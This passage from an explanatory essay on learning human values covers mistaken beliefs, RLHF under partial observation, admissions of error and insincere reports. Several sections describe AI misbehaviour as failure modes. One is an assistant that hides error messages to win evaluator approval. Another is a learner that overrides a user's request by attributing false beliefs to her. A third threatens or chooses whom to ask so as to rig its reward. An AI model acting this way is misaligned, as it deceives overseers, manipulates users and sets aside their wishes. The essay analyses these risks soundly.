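Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain this route or a similar one that ended at the donut store. They cited false beliefs or simple preferences more often than temptation. Another 120 people, who learned that the walker had accurate knowledge and had chosen the vegetarian cafe before, rated temptation as the best explanation. What observers assume about a person's knowledge therefore seems to affect what they infer about the person's desires, though the second group also had more evidence about his tastes. In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose donuts twice and the cafe once. 54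 percent judged that he preferred the cafe, close to the model's 59 percent, but the margin of error was 7 points, so they may have been evenly split.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) offers stronger evidence. Participants watched a hungry student walk past a Korean food truck to look behind a building. He found a Lebanese truck there, turned around and went back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck, although none appeared in the scene.

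The researchers' model makes the same inference by tracking what the student could see from each spot. They compared it with a version in which he always knows where the trucks are. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with people's judgments in 73 such scenes.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Infers beliefs and desires together | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 |
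| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second row matters most for learning values because assuming that people know the facts made the model worse at inferring what they want, as well as what they believe. In the third row, a crude rule matched people's judgments of belief about as well as the full model did, but did worst on desires.

The student in these scenes never speaks. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extended the approach to sentences about belief. Participants watched a player search boxes for the keys to reach a gem, and some of them wrote sentences such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty." About 200 others rated how likely such sentences were to be true. The model works in three steps:

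1. A language model translates the sentence into a formal claim about probabilities. "Believes" means that the player gives something a probability of at least 0.75, "might" at least 0.2 and "must" at least 0.95. The researchers chose these thresholds to fit the ratings.
2. A second component infers the player's goal and beliefs from the moves so far and from what the player has seen.
3. The model checks how well the claim fits those beliefs.

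Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.76. The correlation was only 0.10 for a version that assumed the player already knew where the keys were, and at best 0.52 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

These sentences describe somebody else's beliefs, but a learner could use the same thresholds when a speaker describes her own. Suppose Dana says, "The motorway might be faster, so take it." If "might" means she thinks there is about a 0.3 probability that the motorway is faster, then wanting to arrive early would be a reason to take the coast road. In the formula above, her request makes sense only if m is greater than 0.4w, so she probably likes the motorway for some other reason. If she had said "The motorway must be faster," the learner couldn't tell whether she also likes motorways.

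All three studies compare their models with human observers, because the walkers and players were animated figures with no real desires to check. The models' inferences about beliefs were much like people's, but the studies didn't measure how often people's inferences are right.

### Language models and mistaken users

Programmers call a request like Dana's an "XY problem." The person wants Y, believes that X is the way to get it, and asks only for help with X. *BASIS* (2026) gives the example of a user who thinks a software package is missing and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is fine, but she is working in the wrong software environment, so reinstalling it will not fix the error.

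*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 requests in which a misconception leads someone to ask the wrong question for their goal. Some came from programming forums, and a language model wrote most of the everyday ones. In one, a baker asks how to thicken icing that keeps sliding off her cupcakes, but it slides because the cupcakes are still warm. The best models usually answered the question as asked (75 to 92 percent of the time) and addressed the underlying goal less often (33 to 71 percent). They pointed out the misconception in at most 63 percent of the forum questions, compared with 79 to 90 percent for human answers.

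The human figures probably overstate how well people do, because the researchers chose forum threads in which somebody had already mentioned an XY problem. But that doesn't explain why the models often failed to write an answer that served the user's underlying goal, even though they picked such an answer up to 84 percent of the time when choosing between two. Telling them the user's real goal helped but didn't close the gap, so inferring what the user wants is only part of the difficulty.

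*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents respond to a user's mistaken belief when they already know the user's goal. It adds a confident but mistaken suggestion, such as a wrong guess about which file contains a bug, to tasks from six existing tests. The original task stays in the instructions, so the agents can ignore the suggestion. On one test of command-line work, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 67 to 36 percent, the largest relative drop in the study, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 68 to 62 percent. In customer-service tasks, scores fell further when the simulated customer demanded a detailed explanation before accepting a better solution. A general warning about XY problems, in which people ask for help with their attempted solution instead of their actual problem, helped only partly. Newer models have since replaced the five in the study and may resist bad suggestions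 better.

The more firmly a user states a false belief, the more likely a model is to go along with it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into questions that assumed the claims were true with varying strength. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims. When the user demanded an article with evidence for the claim, the failure rate was 37 to 70 percent. Some of those failures may have occurred more because the model was following the demand than because it accepted the claim.

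Training assistants to look harder for mistakes also leads to false alarms. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that most real questions rest on true assumptions, while many tests consist largely of questions that don't. Suppose 5 percent of requests rest on a false belief, and an assistant catches 80 percent of these but also suspects a mistake in 10 percent of sound requests. Only about 30 percent of its suspicions will be right. When a user simply prefers motorways, such an assistant would often assume they don't know about the traffic.

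### Feedback from people who saw only part of what happened

False beliefs also affect what people say about a system's behavior afterward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people compare two pieces of behavior, which they can judge only by what they think happened, and the system learns to produce what they prefer.

Suppose Dana sleeps through two journeys and then says which she preferred. The first took the coast road and the second took the motorway. She has it the wrong way around, and gives a 70 percent chance that the first took the motorway and a 20 percent chance that the second did. If a motorway journey is worth x to her and a coastal one y, the difference between the two journeys, as she sees it, is

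(0.7x + 0.3y) − (0.2x + 0.8y) = 0.5(x − y).

If Dana likes motorways, she will tend to prefer the first journey, and a learner that matches her answer to the actual routes will conclude that she likes the coast road. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead proposes matching feedback to what the person believed had happened. A learner that knows Dana's probabilities can then recover x − y. But if she gives the motorway a 70 percent chance on both journeys, she expects to like them equally whatever x and y are, so her answer doesn't show which road she prefers.

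In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result. They represent the evaluator's beliefs as a matrix B, in which each row gives the probability of every possible course of events after one set of observations. If G lists how good each course of events is, the evaluator's comparisons depend only on B·G. If some reward function could produce G′, and B·G′ = 0, then adding G′ to G changes no comparison. So even a learner that knows B exactly may be unable to determine what the evaluator values. If the only such G′ is zero, the comparisons determine G up to a constant, and small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors about G.

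In Lang and colleagues' example of a system that ignores this problem, an assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. An evaluator who sees no errors, and isn't suspicious enough, will prefer a hidden failure to a visible one, so the assistant learns to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues also prove a result for cases where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If a system maximizes such feedback but acts suboptimally, then compared with the best behavior, it must make people overestimate its work more, give up real value to correct their underestimates, or both.

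Scott Emmons, who worked on the paper, illustrates both in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using the example of a child who would rather play than clean the house. The child may sweep the dirt under the couch. He may also carry his broom through the living room repeatedly so that his parents see him working, which interrupts their television watching and slows down the cleaning.

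Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best behavior in three of four small simulations, while standard training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck because, according to their theory, the feedback in that case did not determine the evaluator's values. Dana's beliefs, unlike those of the simulated evaluators, would also not be known exactly.

### Honest error in formal models of speech

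If Dana had said, "The motorway is faster," she would have been sincere but wrong. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, present a logic for judging what people say that separates sincerity from accuracy. They would call her statement an "erroneous truth." An "erroneous lie" is a statement meant to deceive that turns out to be true, as when a prisoner in a story by Jean-Paul Sartre tries to mislead his captors about a comrade's hiding place and accidentally names the right one. A learner that labeled every false statement a lie would distrust Dana for a mistake about the traffic.

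A second paper, *Honest but Wrong* (2026), by Icard and colleagues, asks what a speaker should do for her listener once she discovers her error. In its example, a legal assistant tells a client that she has 30 days to appeal, then learns that the limit is 15. A duty to be honest when speaking does not require a correction, because discovering the error does not make the original statement dishonest. The paper therefore adds a duty not to let a listener go on believing what the speaker no longer believes.

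Suppose Dana follows that second duty. If she says that the motorway is faster, passes a sign about the roadworks and doesn't correct herself, the car can infer that she probably missed the sign. But both papers assume the speaker's beliefs are already known, so they can help classify an error only after somebody has established what she believed.

### Whether informed preferences are what matter

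The natural next step is to serve Dana's informed preference, what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi defended a view of this kind. In the example, it means setting b to its correct value of 0 and taking the motorway only if m is greater than w. Few people would count Dana's ignorance of the roadworks among her values.

But this gives the learner discretion over what counts as Dana wanting something. Suppose the car has estimated that she dislikes motorways (m = −0.5). It can still explain her request by assuming that she cares about time (w = 1) and is sure the motorway is faster (b = 1), which gives an expected gain of 0.5. It can then take the coast road on the grounds that this is what she really wants. For any dislike of motorways, some combination of concern for time and false belief would make her ask for one anyway, and a learner that can freely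 choose which beliefs to attribute to her can justify overruling any request in the same way.

It is also often unclear which of Dana's beliefs are factual errors. The car can check her belief about the roadworks, but if she refuses a medical treatment because of her religion, or saves because she thinks thrift makes people better, a learner that "corrects" those beliefs replaces her judgment with its own. Information can also change what people want without correcting any mistake. A film of a motorway accident might put Dana off motorways even if she already knew the accident rate, so whoever selects the facts has some control over her informed preference.

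A partial solution is to tell Dana the facts instead of guessing what she would want if she knew them. The car can say that the motorway is fifteen minutes slower today and ask which road she wants. If she rejects the correction, the car may learn that its map is out of date. This isn't possible when the learner has only a recording of what she said, and asking about every small decision would be tiresome.

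When the car cannot ask, it has the strongest case for departing from her words if she has given a reason it can check. If she said she was late, the coast road serves her stated purpose. If she said only "Take the motorway," then on the figures above, the car would override a real preference for motorways nearly a third of the time by taking the coast road.

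## What people's admissions of error reveal about their biases

Suppose Dana spends this month's $200 on a winter coat and regrets it a week later. A learner should draw different conclusions depending on what she regrets about the purchase.

| What Dana says | What went wrong, if she is right | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| "It's been warm ever since. I've hardly worn it." | The outcome | Nothing, since she couldn't have known |
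| "I thought it was waterproof." | Her beliefs | Checking the label |
| "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it." | How she decides | A day's delay, or a locked account |

All three remarks reveal something about Dana's values, such as wanting a coat she can use or money she can keep, but only the last reveals much about her planner. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests that people come to see themselves as partly irrational by regretting their own actions and not just the results. The last remark also makes it less likely that Dana acted on a false belief, because she says she knew better at the time.

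An admission of error can help a learner tell a weak-willed saver from a sensible spender. In the payday example, a learner started out 90 percent sure that Dana follows her values. After five paydays and one statement that she wants to save, it put the chance that she values saving at 53 percent. Suppose savers who have overspent would admit to a mistake 40 percent of the time, and contented spenders would say the same thing 10 percent of the time to seem prudent. Dana's admission would then raise the chance to 82 percent. If both groups would say it equally often, the chance would stay at 53 percent. The learner still has to assume something about why people admit mistakes, since a mirror speaker would use the same words.

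Dana's admission is also better evidence of how she makes decisions when it comes before she knows how the purchase turned out. If the coat's seam has already split, she may remember doubts that she never had.

### When an influence counts as a bias

To call a decision a mistake, Dana needs some idea of what should have influenced it. Armstrong illustrates this with anchoring, the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing a high number, even an irrelevant one. He imagines three versions of the experiment:

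- In a calm university room, buyers hear a random number before they make an offer.
- The seller either compliments or insults the buyers first.
- The seller does the same, but the buyers know that the whole exchange, including their decision, will be broadcast to the world.

Armstrong expects that people would pay more after a compliment than after an insult. If so, all three versions could produce the same pattern of offers. Yet he would call the first a bias, the second something in between, and the last perfectly rational. People think random numbers are irrelevant to what they value, but they care about being insulted, especially in public. Similarly, nobody thinks it irrational to prefer cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason to want different food. On this account, people call an influence a bias when they judge it irrelevant to what they care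 about.

A reader replied that someone could enjoy being anchored. Such a person might pay extra for the experience, as others pay for a film, and an observer who didn't know this would think she was losing money by mistake. Armstrong's account allows for this person, but a learner can't identify her from her purchases. It could ask, and most people would probably say the anchoring number shouldn't have affected them.

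An admission of error can identify a bias without revealing what something is worth to the person. Suppose Dana offers $40 for headphones after hearing a high number and $24 after hearing a low one. If she says the number shouldn't have affected her offer, at least one offer was wrong, but the headphones could be worth $24 to her, $40 or something in between. If she instead offered $40 after the seller complimented her and $24 after the seller insulted her, she might stand by both offers, because she'd rather not give her money to a rude seller.

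### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Economists have tested whether people reject their own choices when they see that those choices conflict. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students, about six rules of rational choice. One was transitivity, which says that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, knowing this could affect their pay. About 85 percent accepted each rule. Only about 11 percent accepted its opposite, which the researchers included to check whether people would accept any rule they were offered.

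Participants then chose between gambles. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. A later online experiment with 500 people did the same for one rule, independence, which says that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which of the two you prefer.

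| Rule that participants had accepted and broken | Changed choices to fit it | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people were much more willing to correct their choices to fit a sensible rule than a silly one. This also held for people who had accepted both a rule and its opposite (40 percent versus 19 percent). But online, people were just as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to less attentive participants. Whatever the cause, the online result shows that people may revise a choice without having discovered a mistake.

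In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They presented the same choice in different ways, for example as a two-stage gamble and as the equivalent single gamble. They then put pairs of answers side by side and asked whether it made sense for the answers to differ, but never asked participants to endorse a rule. They invited some of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 came.

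These 237 participants made inconsistent pairs of answers consistent 46 percent of the time. When their answers already agreed, they changed them only 1.9 percent of the time, so being asked to reconsider was not enough to make people switch. However, on the screen for inconsistent pairs, participants also read that they had chosen one option in one question and the other option in another. Some may have taken this as a hint to make their answers match.

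When participants explained their revisions, they said in 46 percent of cases that they had made a mistake at first, and in 38 percent that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the rule, but a learner should treat them differently, because someone who reports a mistake is describing a flaw in how she decided, while someone whose wants have changed may have chosen correctly the first time.

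The revisions partly lasted. Participants' choices contained 22 percent of the possible inconsistencies at the start of the first session and 8 percent at the end of the second, although some inconsistency returned between sessions. Their choices became only slightly more stable from one session to the next. Initial choices agreed across the two sessions 68 percent of the time, and revised choices 72 percent. Most participants faced different amounts of money the second time, but among those who faced the same amounts, the figures were still only 73 percent and 78 percent.

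### People who stand by the supposed mistake

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, 2026) suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the rules look too attractive by presenting them beside absurd ones. Their own study left out the absurd rules, let people review all their choices and not just the conflicting ones, and used gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules.

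In one pair, a random number from 1 to 100 decides the prize:

| Number | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20 percent chance of €30, but A gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and B only 38 percent. A is better by the rule of dominance, under which one gamble beats another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some. But if the number drawn is above 80, anyone who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid that disappointment might knowingly choose B. As with the insult, whether this is an error depends on whether they think disappointment should count.

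Herweg and colleagues studied 237 students, counting each student's response to each rule as one case. About a quarter of the cases involved a violation they could clearly classify. They called a violation a mistake if the student finally accepted the rule and changed her choices to fit, and intentional if she rejected the rule and kept breaking it. About 70 percent of these violations were intentional. Dominance was the exception, with mistakes and intentional violations about equally common.

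This result depends on whom the researchers count. When they considered only people who had accepted the rule at the outset, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, leaving it at 13 percent for dominance and 63 percent for branch independence, a relative of independence. "Intentional" may also be too strong. In about 70 percent of the cases with that label, people had rejected the rule at the start and never changed their minds. Some had probably thought it through, while others may have been tired or not understood the rule.

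### When arguments work in both directions

Economists have disagreed about such cases since 1952, when Maurice Allais presented Leonard Savage with a pair of choices that led him to violate his own theory. In the standard version, there are 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Ticket 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | $0 | $1 million |
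| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $5 million | $0 | $0 |

Many people choose A over B but D over C. This combination violates Savage's principle, because tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. On reflection, Savage changed one of his answers and wrote that he had "corrected an error." Allais thought the original answers were reasonable, since only A guarantees a fortune.

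In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people an argument against whichever position their choices had supported. Few changed their minds, and violating Savage's principle remained the most common response. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but a later experiment with 147 people and real payments had a similar result. Of the 60 people who had violated the principle, 53 percent obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 36 percent switched to Allais's pattern after reading his. The overall share of people violating the principle was about 41 percent both before and after.

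A researcher who presented only Savage's argument would have concluded that about half of the people who violated the principle had made a mistake, while one who presented only Allais's would have concluded the same about a third of those who obeyed it. Savage's argument persuaded a significantly larger share, so people were not simply doing as they were told. Still, when people change their answer after hearing only one side, the change is partly evidence of how persuasive the argument was. If Dana's assistant lectures her about pensions and she then calls the coat a mistake, the assistant learns less than if she had said so unprompted.

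### Biases that people don't notice

Dana can admit only the errors she recognizes. In 2002, Emily Pronin and colleagues reported that people rate themselves as less prone to common biases than others, which they called the bias blind spot. In 2015, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure it. Only one of 661 people said they were more biased than average, and people with a larger blind spot were more likely to ignore advice. But these ratings are general comparisons with other people, and someone who thinks she is less biased than most can still admit that she shouldn't have bought a coat.

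People may also avoid admitting a mistake by changing what they want. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, model someone whose later choices maximize a weighted sum of what is actually good for her and a rationale that makes her earlier choice look sensible. For example, if Dana buys an expensive ski pass and finds that she dislikes skiing, she may keep going because staying home would make the purchase look foolish. A learner would then hear no regret and see her ski every weekend, and both would wrongly suggest that she likes skiing.

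Because people can miss their own biases and rationalize their choices, a learner should not treat silence or denial as good evidence that Dana chose well. The same tendencies seem to make people reluctant to admit error, so an admission may be more informative.

Even when people admit a mistake, they may be wrong about its cause. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent preferred the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Ben Newell and David Shanks later objected that position may have worked indirectly. Shoppers who examined the stockings from left to right might really have judged the last pair the best, in which case they reported their thoughts accurately.

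In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. Some justified the choice with details that appeared only in the face they had rejected. Researchers have since found this "choice blindness" with jam, tea and moral opinions. In one survey, 69 percent of 160 people accepted at least one of two moral statements that the researchers had secretly reversed.

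In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found that 33 percent of people noticed when the face they had chosen was swapped for another, but 80 percent did when an interviewer first guided them through recalling how they had chosen. It is also easier to overlook a swap between two strangers' faces than to forget having wanted for years to save money.

The learner should therefore separate Dana's judgment that she made a mistake from her explanation of why she made it. If she says, "The coat was a mistake, I always overspend when I'm tired," the learner can check the explanation by comparing her spending on days when she slept well and days when she slept badly. If tiredness makes no difference, she may have invented the explanation, but she could still be right that she shouldn't have bought the coat. The learner also needs an accurate record of what she chose, because people sometimes explain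 and defend choices they never made.

### Which revisions to trust

How much a revision reveals depends on how often people revise choices that were not mistakes. Let f be the share of conflicting choices that are real mistakes by the person's own standards, m the chance that she corrects a real mistake, and d the chance that she makes the same change for another reason, such as deference. Then

share revised = f·m + (1 − f)·d

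chance that a revision corrects a real mistake = f·m / (f·m + (1 − f)·d).

Suppose people revise 80 percent of their real mistakes (m), a figure that none of these studies measured. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data, people revised 47 percent of conflicts. If the 20 percent who changed their choices to fit silly rules are a fair estimate of d, the share of choices people revise even though they weren't mistakes, then about 77 percent of the revisions corrected real mistakes. In Benjamin and colleagues' data, using the 1.9 percent of already consistent answers that people changed as d gives 98 percent. In the online data, d is as high as the overall revision rate, so the formula gives no evidence of real mistakes. The estimate can therefore depend as much on the comparison used for d as on how often people revise.

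A reasonable rule for a learner is to give a revision more weight when it meets three conditions:

- **Dana raises it herself.** This reduces the risk that she is deferring to the assistant, though she may still want to seem prudent.
- **She sees both options.** The assistant should describe them equally favorably and make it as easy to keep the original choice as to change it.
- **It lasts.** She should give the same answer weeks later, without a reminder of what she said before.

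Lasting regret does not always show that a choice was a mistake. Dana may regret her spending every Sunday and enjoy it every payday, so both attitudes are stable. The learner could ask her about it on both days. If she calls the spending a mistake both times, that is good evidence of weak will. If on payday she calls her Sunday resolutions a mistake, her admissions conflict, and the learner needs a further normative assumption to choose between them.

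Researchers could test the rule by giving participants values to pursue, as in the mushroom and flight experiments, and using time pressure or random numbers to cause errors. Because they would know which choices were wrong, they could measure m and d directly and check whether revisions that met the three conditions were more often correct. They could also measure deference by randomly assigning participants to receive hints in opposite directions.

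Assigned values would not reproduce the temptation Dana feels on payday, so a second test should use people's own money. People who call their spending a mistake could choose to lock part of their next paycheck, with an easy way to cancel. If the rule works, those whose admissions met all three conditions should keep the lock more often than the others and be less likely to regret it, both on payday and afterward.

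## What happens when speakers are insincere

Suppose a robot points a gun at Dana and asks whether she is happy, and she says she has never been happier. Anyone watching would conclude that she is lying to stay alive, but a learner that takes reports at face value would conclude that she enjoys having a gun pointed at her. More data would make this worse. If people say they are happy 60 percent of the time when nobody is threatening them, and every time when somebody is, the learner will infer that threats make people happier and may start threatening them.

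A better speaker model solves this case. At gunpoint, Dana would call herself happy whether or not she was, so the learner should conclude nothing about her happiness from her words. Ordinary pressure, such as her wish to impress her adviser, is harder to spot because, unlike someone speaking ironically, she wants the listener to believe her.

### When the learner can change the answer

A learner that also acts on what it hears may have a reason to influence what people say. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1. The child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor," so a child who wants the highest score will ask the mother, even if asking her loses a point, because 9 is still more than 1. Yet asking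 the father would have been a point better whichever career was right.

Dana's assistant could do the same. Suppose she calls her spending a mistake on Sundays and defends it on paydays. If the assistant treats her answer as settling what she values, and a wish to spend is easier to satisfy than a wish to save, it will ask her on payday, when she defends her spending.

A reader of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gave a more disturbing example, in which an assistant is deciding whether to give a man heroin or ask him first. If it gives him the heroin, it will see his ecstasy and learn a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, he will refuse, and it will learn one that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking is better under both reward functions, but the assistant scores 5 by giving him heroin and only 1 by asking.

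Armstrong and colleagues call a learner "unriggable" if its expected conclusion does not depend on its own actions. In symbols,

Σ P(h | π) · e(h), summed over h, is the same for every policy π.

Here h is a possible course of events, and e(h) is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probabilities the learner gives them after h. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every reward function it could learn.

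A learner meets this condition if it treats reports as evidence about something its actions can't change. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Dana liked its work last month. If it asks politely and she answers honestly, it has a 60 percent chance of hearing yes. If it threatens her, she will say yes whether or not she liked the work. An assistant that understands why will keep its estimate at 60 percent, so it gains nothing from the threat. But if the assistant defines her opinion as whatever she says, threatening her raises its expected estimate from 60 to 100 percent.

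Being unriggable does not rule out all manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse that goal. The chance that its final goal is for white to win is one half whether or not it does this, so the learner is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stronger condition, "uninfluenceable," under which the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can learn but cannot alter.

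One way to achieve this is to tell an agent to follow the instructions that someone would have put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could forge a message, but the forgery would not be evidence of what the person would have written. In a simulation where both parents would have said "doctor," an ordinary learner avoided asking either of them and went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own count but −0.1 by the correct reward function, under which the learner that used the counterfactual rule scored 0.9.

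Similarly, Dana's assistant could try to work out what she would have said if it had never advised her. That would remove its reason to pressure her, but she may have had her own reasons to mislead people even before it advised her.

### Three reports that agree

Suppose Dana tells her assistant on three occasions that she wants to save. The assistant starts at even odds and assumes that each report is 90 percent likely to be accurate. If the reports go wrong independently, the odds that she wants to save are

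(0.9 / 0.1)³ = 729 to 1.

Now suppose that a single lasting motive, such as a wish to look prudent, affects all three reports, so they are either all accurate or all false. The second and third reports then add no evidence, and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Among 1,000 people who made the same three statements, about 100 would really prefer to spend, while an assistant that assumed the reports were independent would expect one or two.

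The assistant can allow for both possibilities. Let m be the probability that a single motive governs all n reports. If they all say that she wants to save, the odds are

(m · 0.9 + (1 − m) · 0.9ⁿ) / (m · 0.1 + (1 − m) · 0.1ⁿ).

| Agreeing reports | Assumes independence (m = 0) | Allows for a single motive (m = 0.1) | Assumes a single motive (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
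| 3 | 729 to 1 | 68 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 40 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

The odds in the middle column eventually fall because someone whose reports are each independently wrong one time in ten would probably have made an error by the tenth report. Ten matching reports therefore suggest that the speaker has a lasting motive to give the same report.

This caution slows learning. If the reports are independent, the assistant has odds of only 68 to 1 after three of them, instead of 729 to 1. But contrary evidence can still reverse its conclusion. If each payday on which Dana spends her money counts four to one in favor of spending, three such paydays would outweigh her ten reports, while the assistant that assumed independence would need sixteen.

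*RoDiF* (2026) shows that if a learner treats every report as certain, a single corrupted preference can rule out the true answer completely. To prevent this, the paper assumes an upper limit on the share of bad reports. With ten reports and a limit of 20 percent, the learner keeps every candidate answer that fits at least eight of them. This makes it less likely to discard the true answer, but leaves it with more candidates to choose from. The limit would not help if one motive made all ten reports false.

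Asking other observers doesn't necessarily provide independent evidence either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five language models judge which of two responses was better. Each model judged under two styles of prompt, which made ten judges in all. The researchers estimated how many independent judges these ten were worth with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

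where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It was 0.21, so the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Better judges shared more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. By the same formula, Dana's three reports are worth three if ρ is 0 and one if ρ is 1. Hossain and colleagues could measure ρ because they had trusted answers to compare with the judgments. Nobody has such answers for Dana's values.

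A bias that everyone shares is especially hard to remove. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that a language model can absorb the shared part of its annotators' bias into the reward it learns. It cannot absorb the parts that differ between annotators, because it never observes which annotator it is answering. So if nearly everyone overstates how much they want to save, a learner may conclude that people value saving more than they do. In the paper's experiments, a separate term in the model captured the shared bias, rather than the reward, but a designer has to decide in advance what that term covers.

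Standard accuracy tests may not reveal that some preferences are false. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained models to score answers after reversing some of the human preferences in their training data. Reversing 10 percent at random lowered accuracy on the standard test by only 0.9 percentage points. Which preferences were reversed mattered more than how many. Reversing 30 percent did limited damage when one answer was clearly better than the other, but nearly destroyed the signal when the two answers were close. With half of all preferences reversed at random, the answers the model picked were no better than random picks, yet the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Wu reversed these preferences deliberately, but a learner can't tell from the data whether a false preference came from an experimenter, a mistake or a lie.

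People may also misreport their preferences strategically, to steer a system that serves many people. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including that person, cares about. They also prove that if nobody can gain by misreporting under a method, that method can, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best policy for a group of k people. They propose a compromise that uses the median of people's estimated preferences, which limits the influence of any one exaggeration. This compromise offers no protection when the assistant serves only Dana, and most of her reasons for misreporting, such as embarrassment or kindness, aren't strategic in this sense.

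### How often people lie

The best-known figures on everyday lying come from *Lying in Everyday Life* (DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues, 1996). For a week, 77 students and 70 people from the surrounding community kept a record of their social interactions and of every time they intentionally tried to mislead someone. They did not have to count saying "fine" when someone asked how they were.

| | Students | Community members |
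|---|---|---|
| Lies per day | 1.96 | 0.97 |
| Lies per social interaction | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Share of lies about feelings and opinions | 37% | 30% |
| Share that faked a positive feeling | 25% | 24% |
| Share that faked a negative feeling | 3% | 1% |
| Share that the liar knew someone had discovered | 23% | 15% |

People lied most about their feelings and opinions, the subject closest to values. They were also far more likely to fake approval than disapproval, so a learner should treat stated likes more cautiously than stated dislikes.

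People differ widely in how often they lie. In Serota, Levine and Boster's *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), about 1,000 adults reported how often they had lied in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65 lies, but 60 percent reported none, and 5 percent reported half of all the lies. Serota and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed the 1996 diaries. These figures depend on people being honest about lying, though Serota and Levine (2014) cite evidence that such self-reports correlate with other measures of how much people lie.

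This concentration makes it riskier to assume that reports are independent. If one speaker in ten always misreported her values and the other nine never did, reports would be accurate 90 percent of the time on average. Three agreeing reports from the same person would then give odds of only 9 to 1 that they were accurate, compared with 729 to 1 if the reports were independent. Real differences between people are less extreme, so the correct odds for most speakers probably lie between these two figures.

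### Whether listeners can tell

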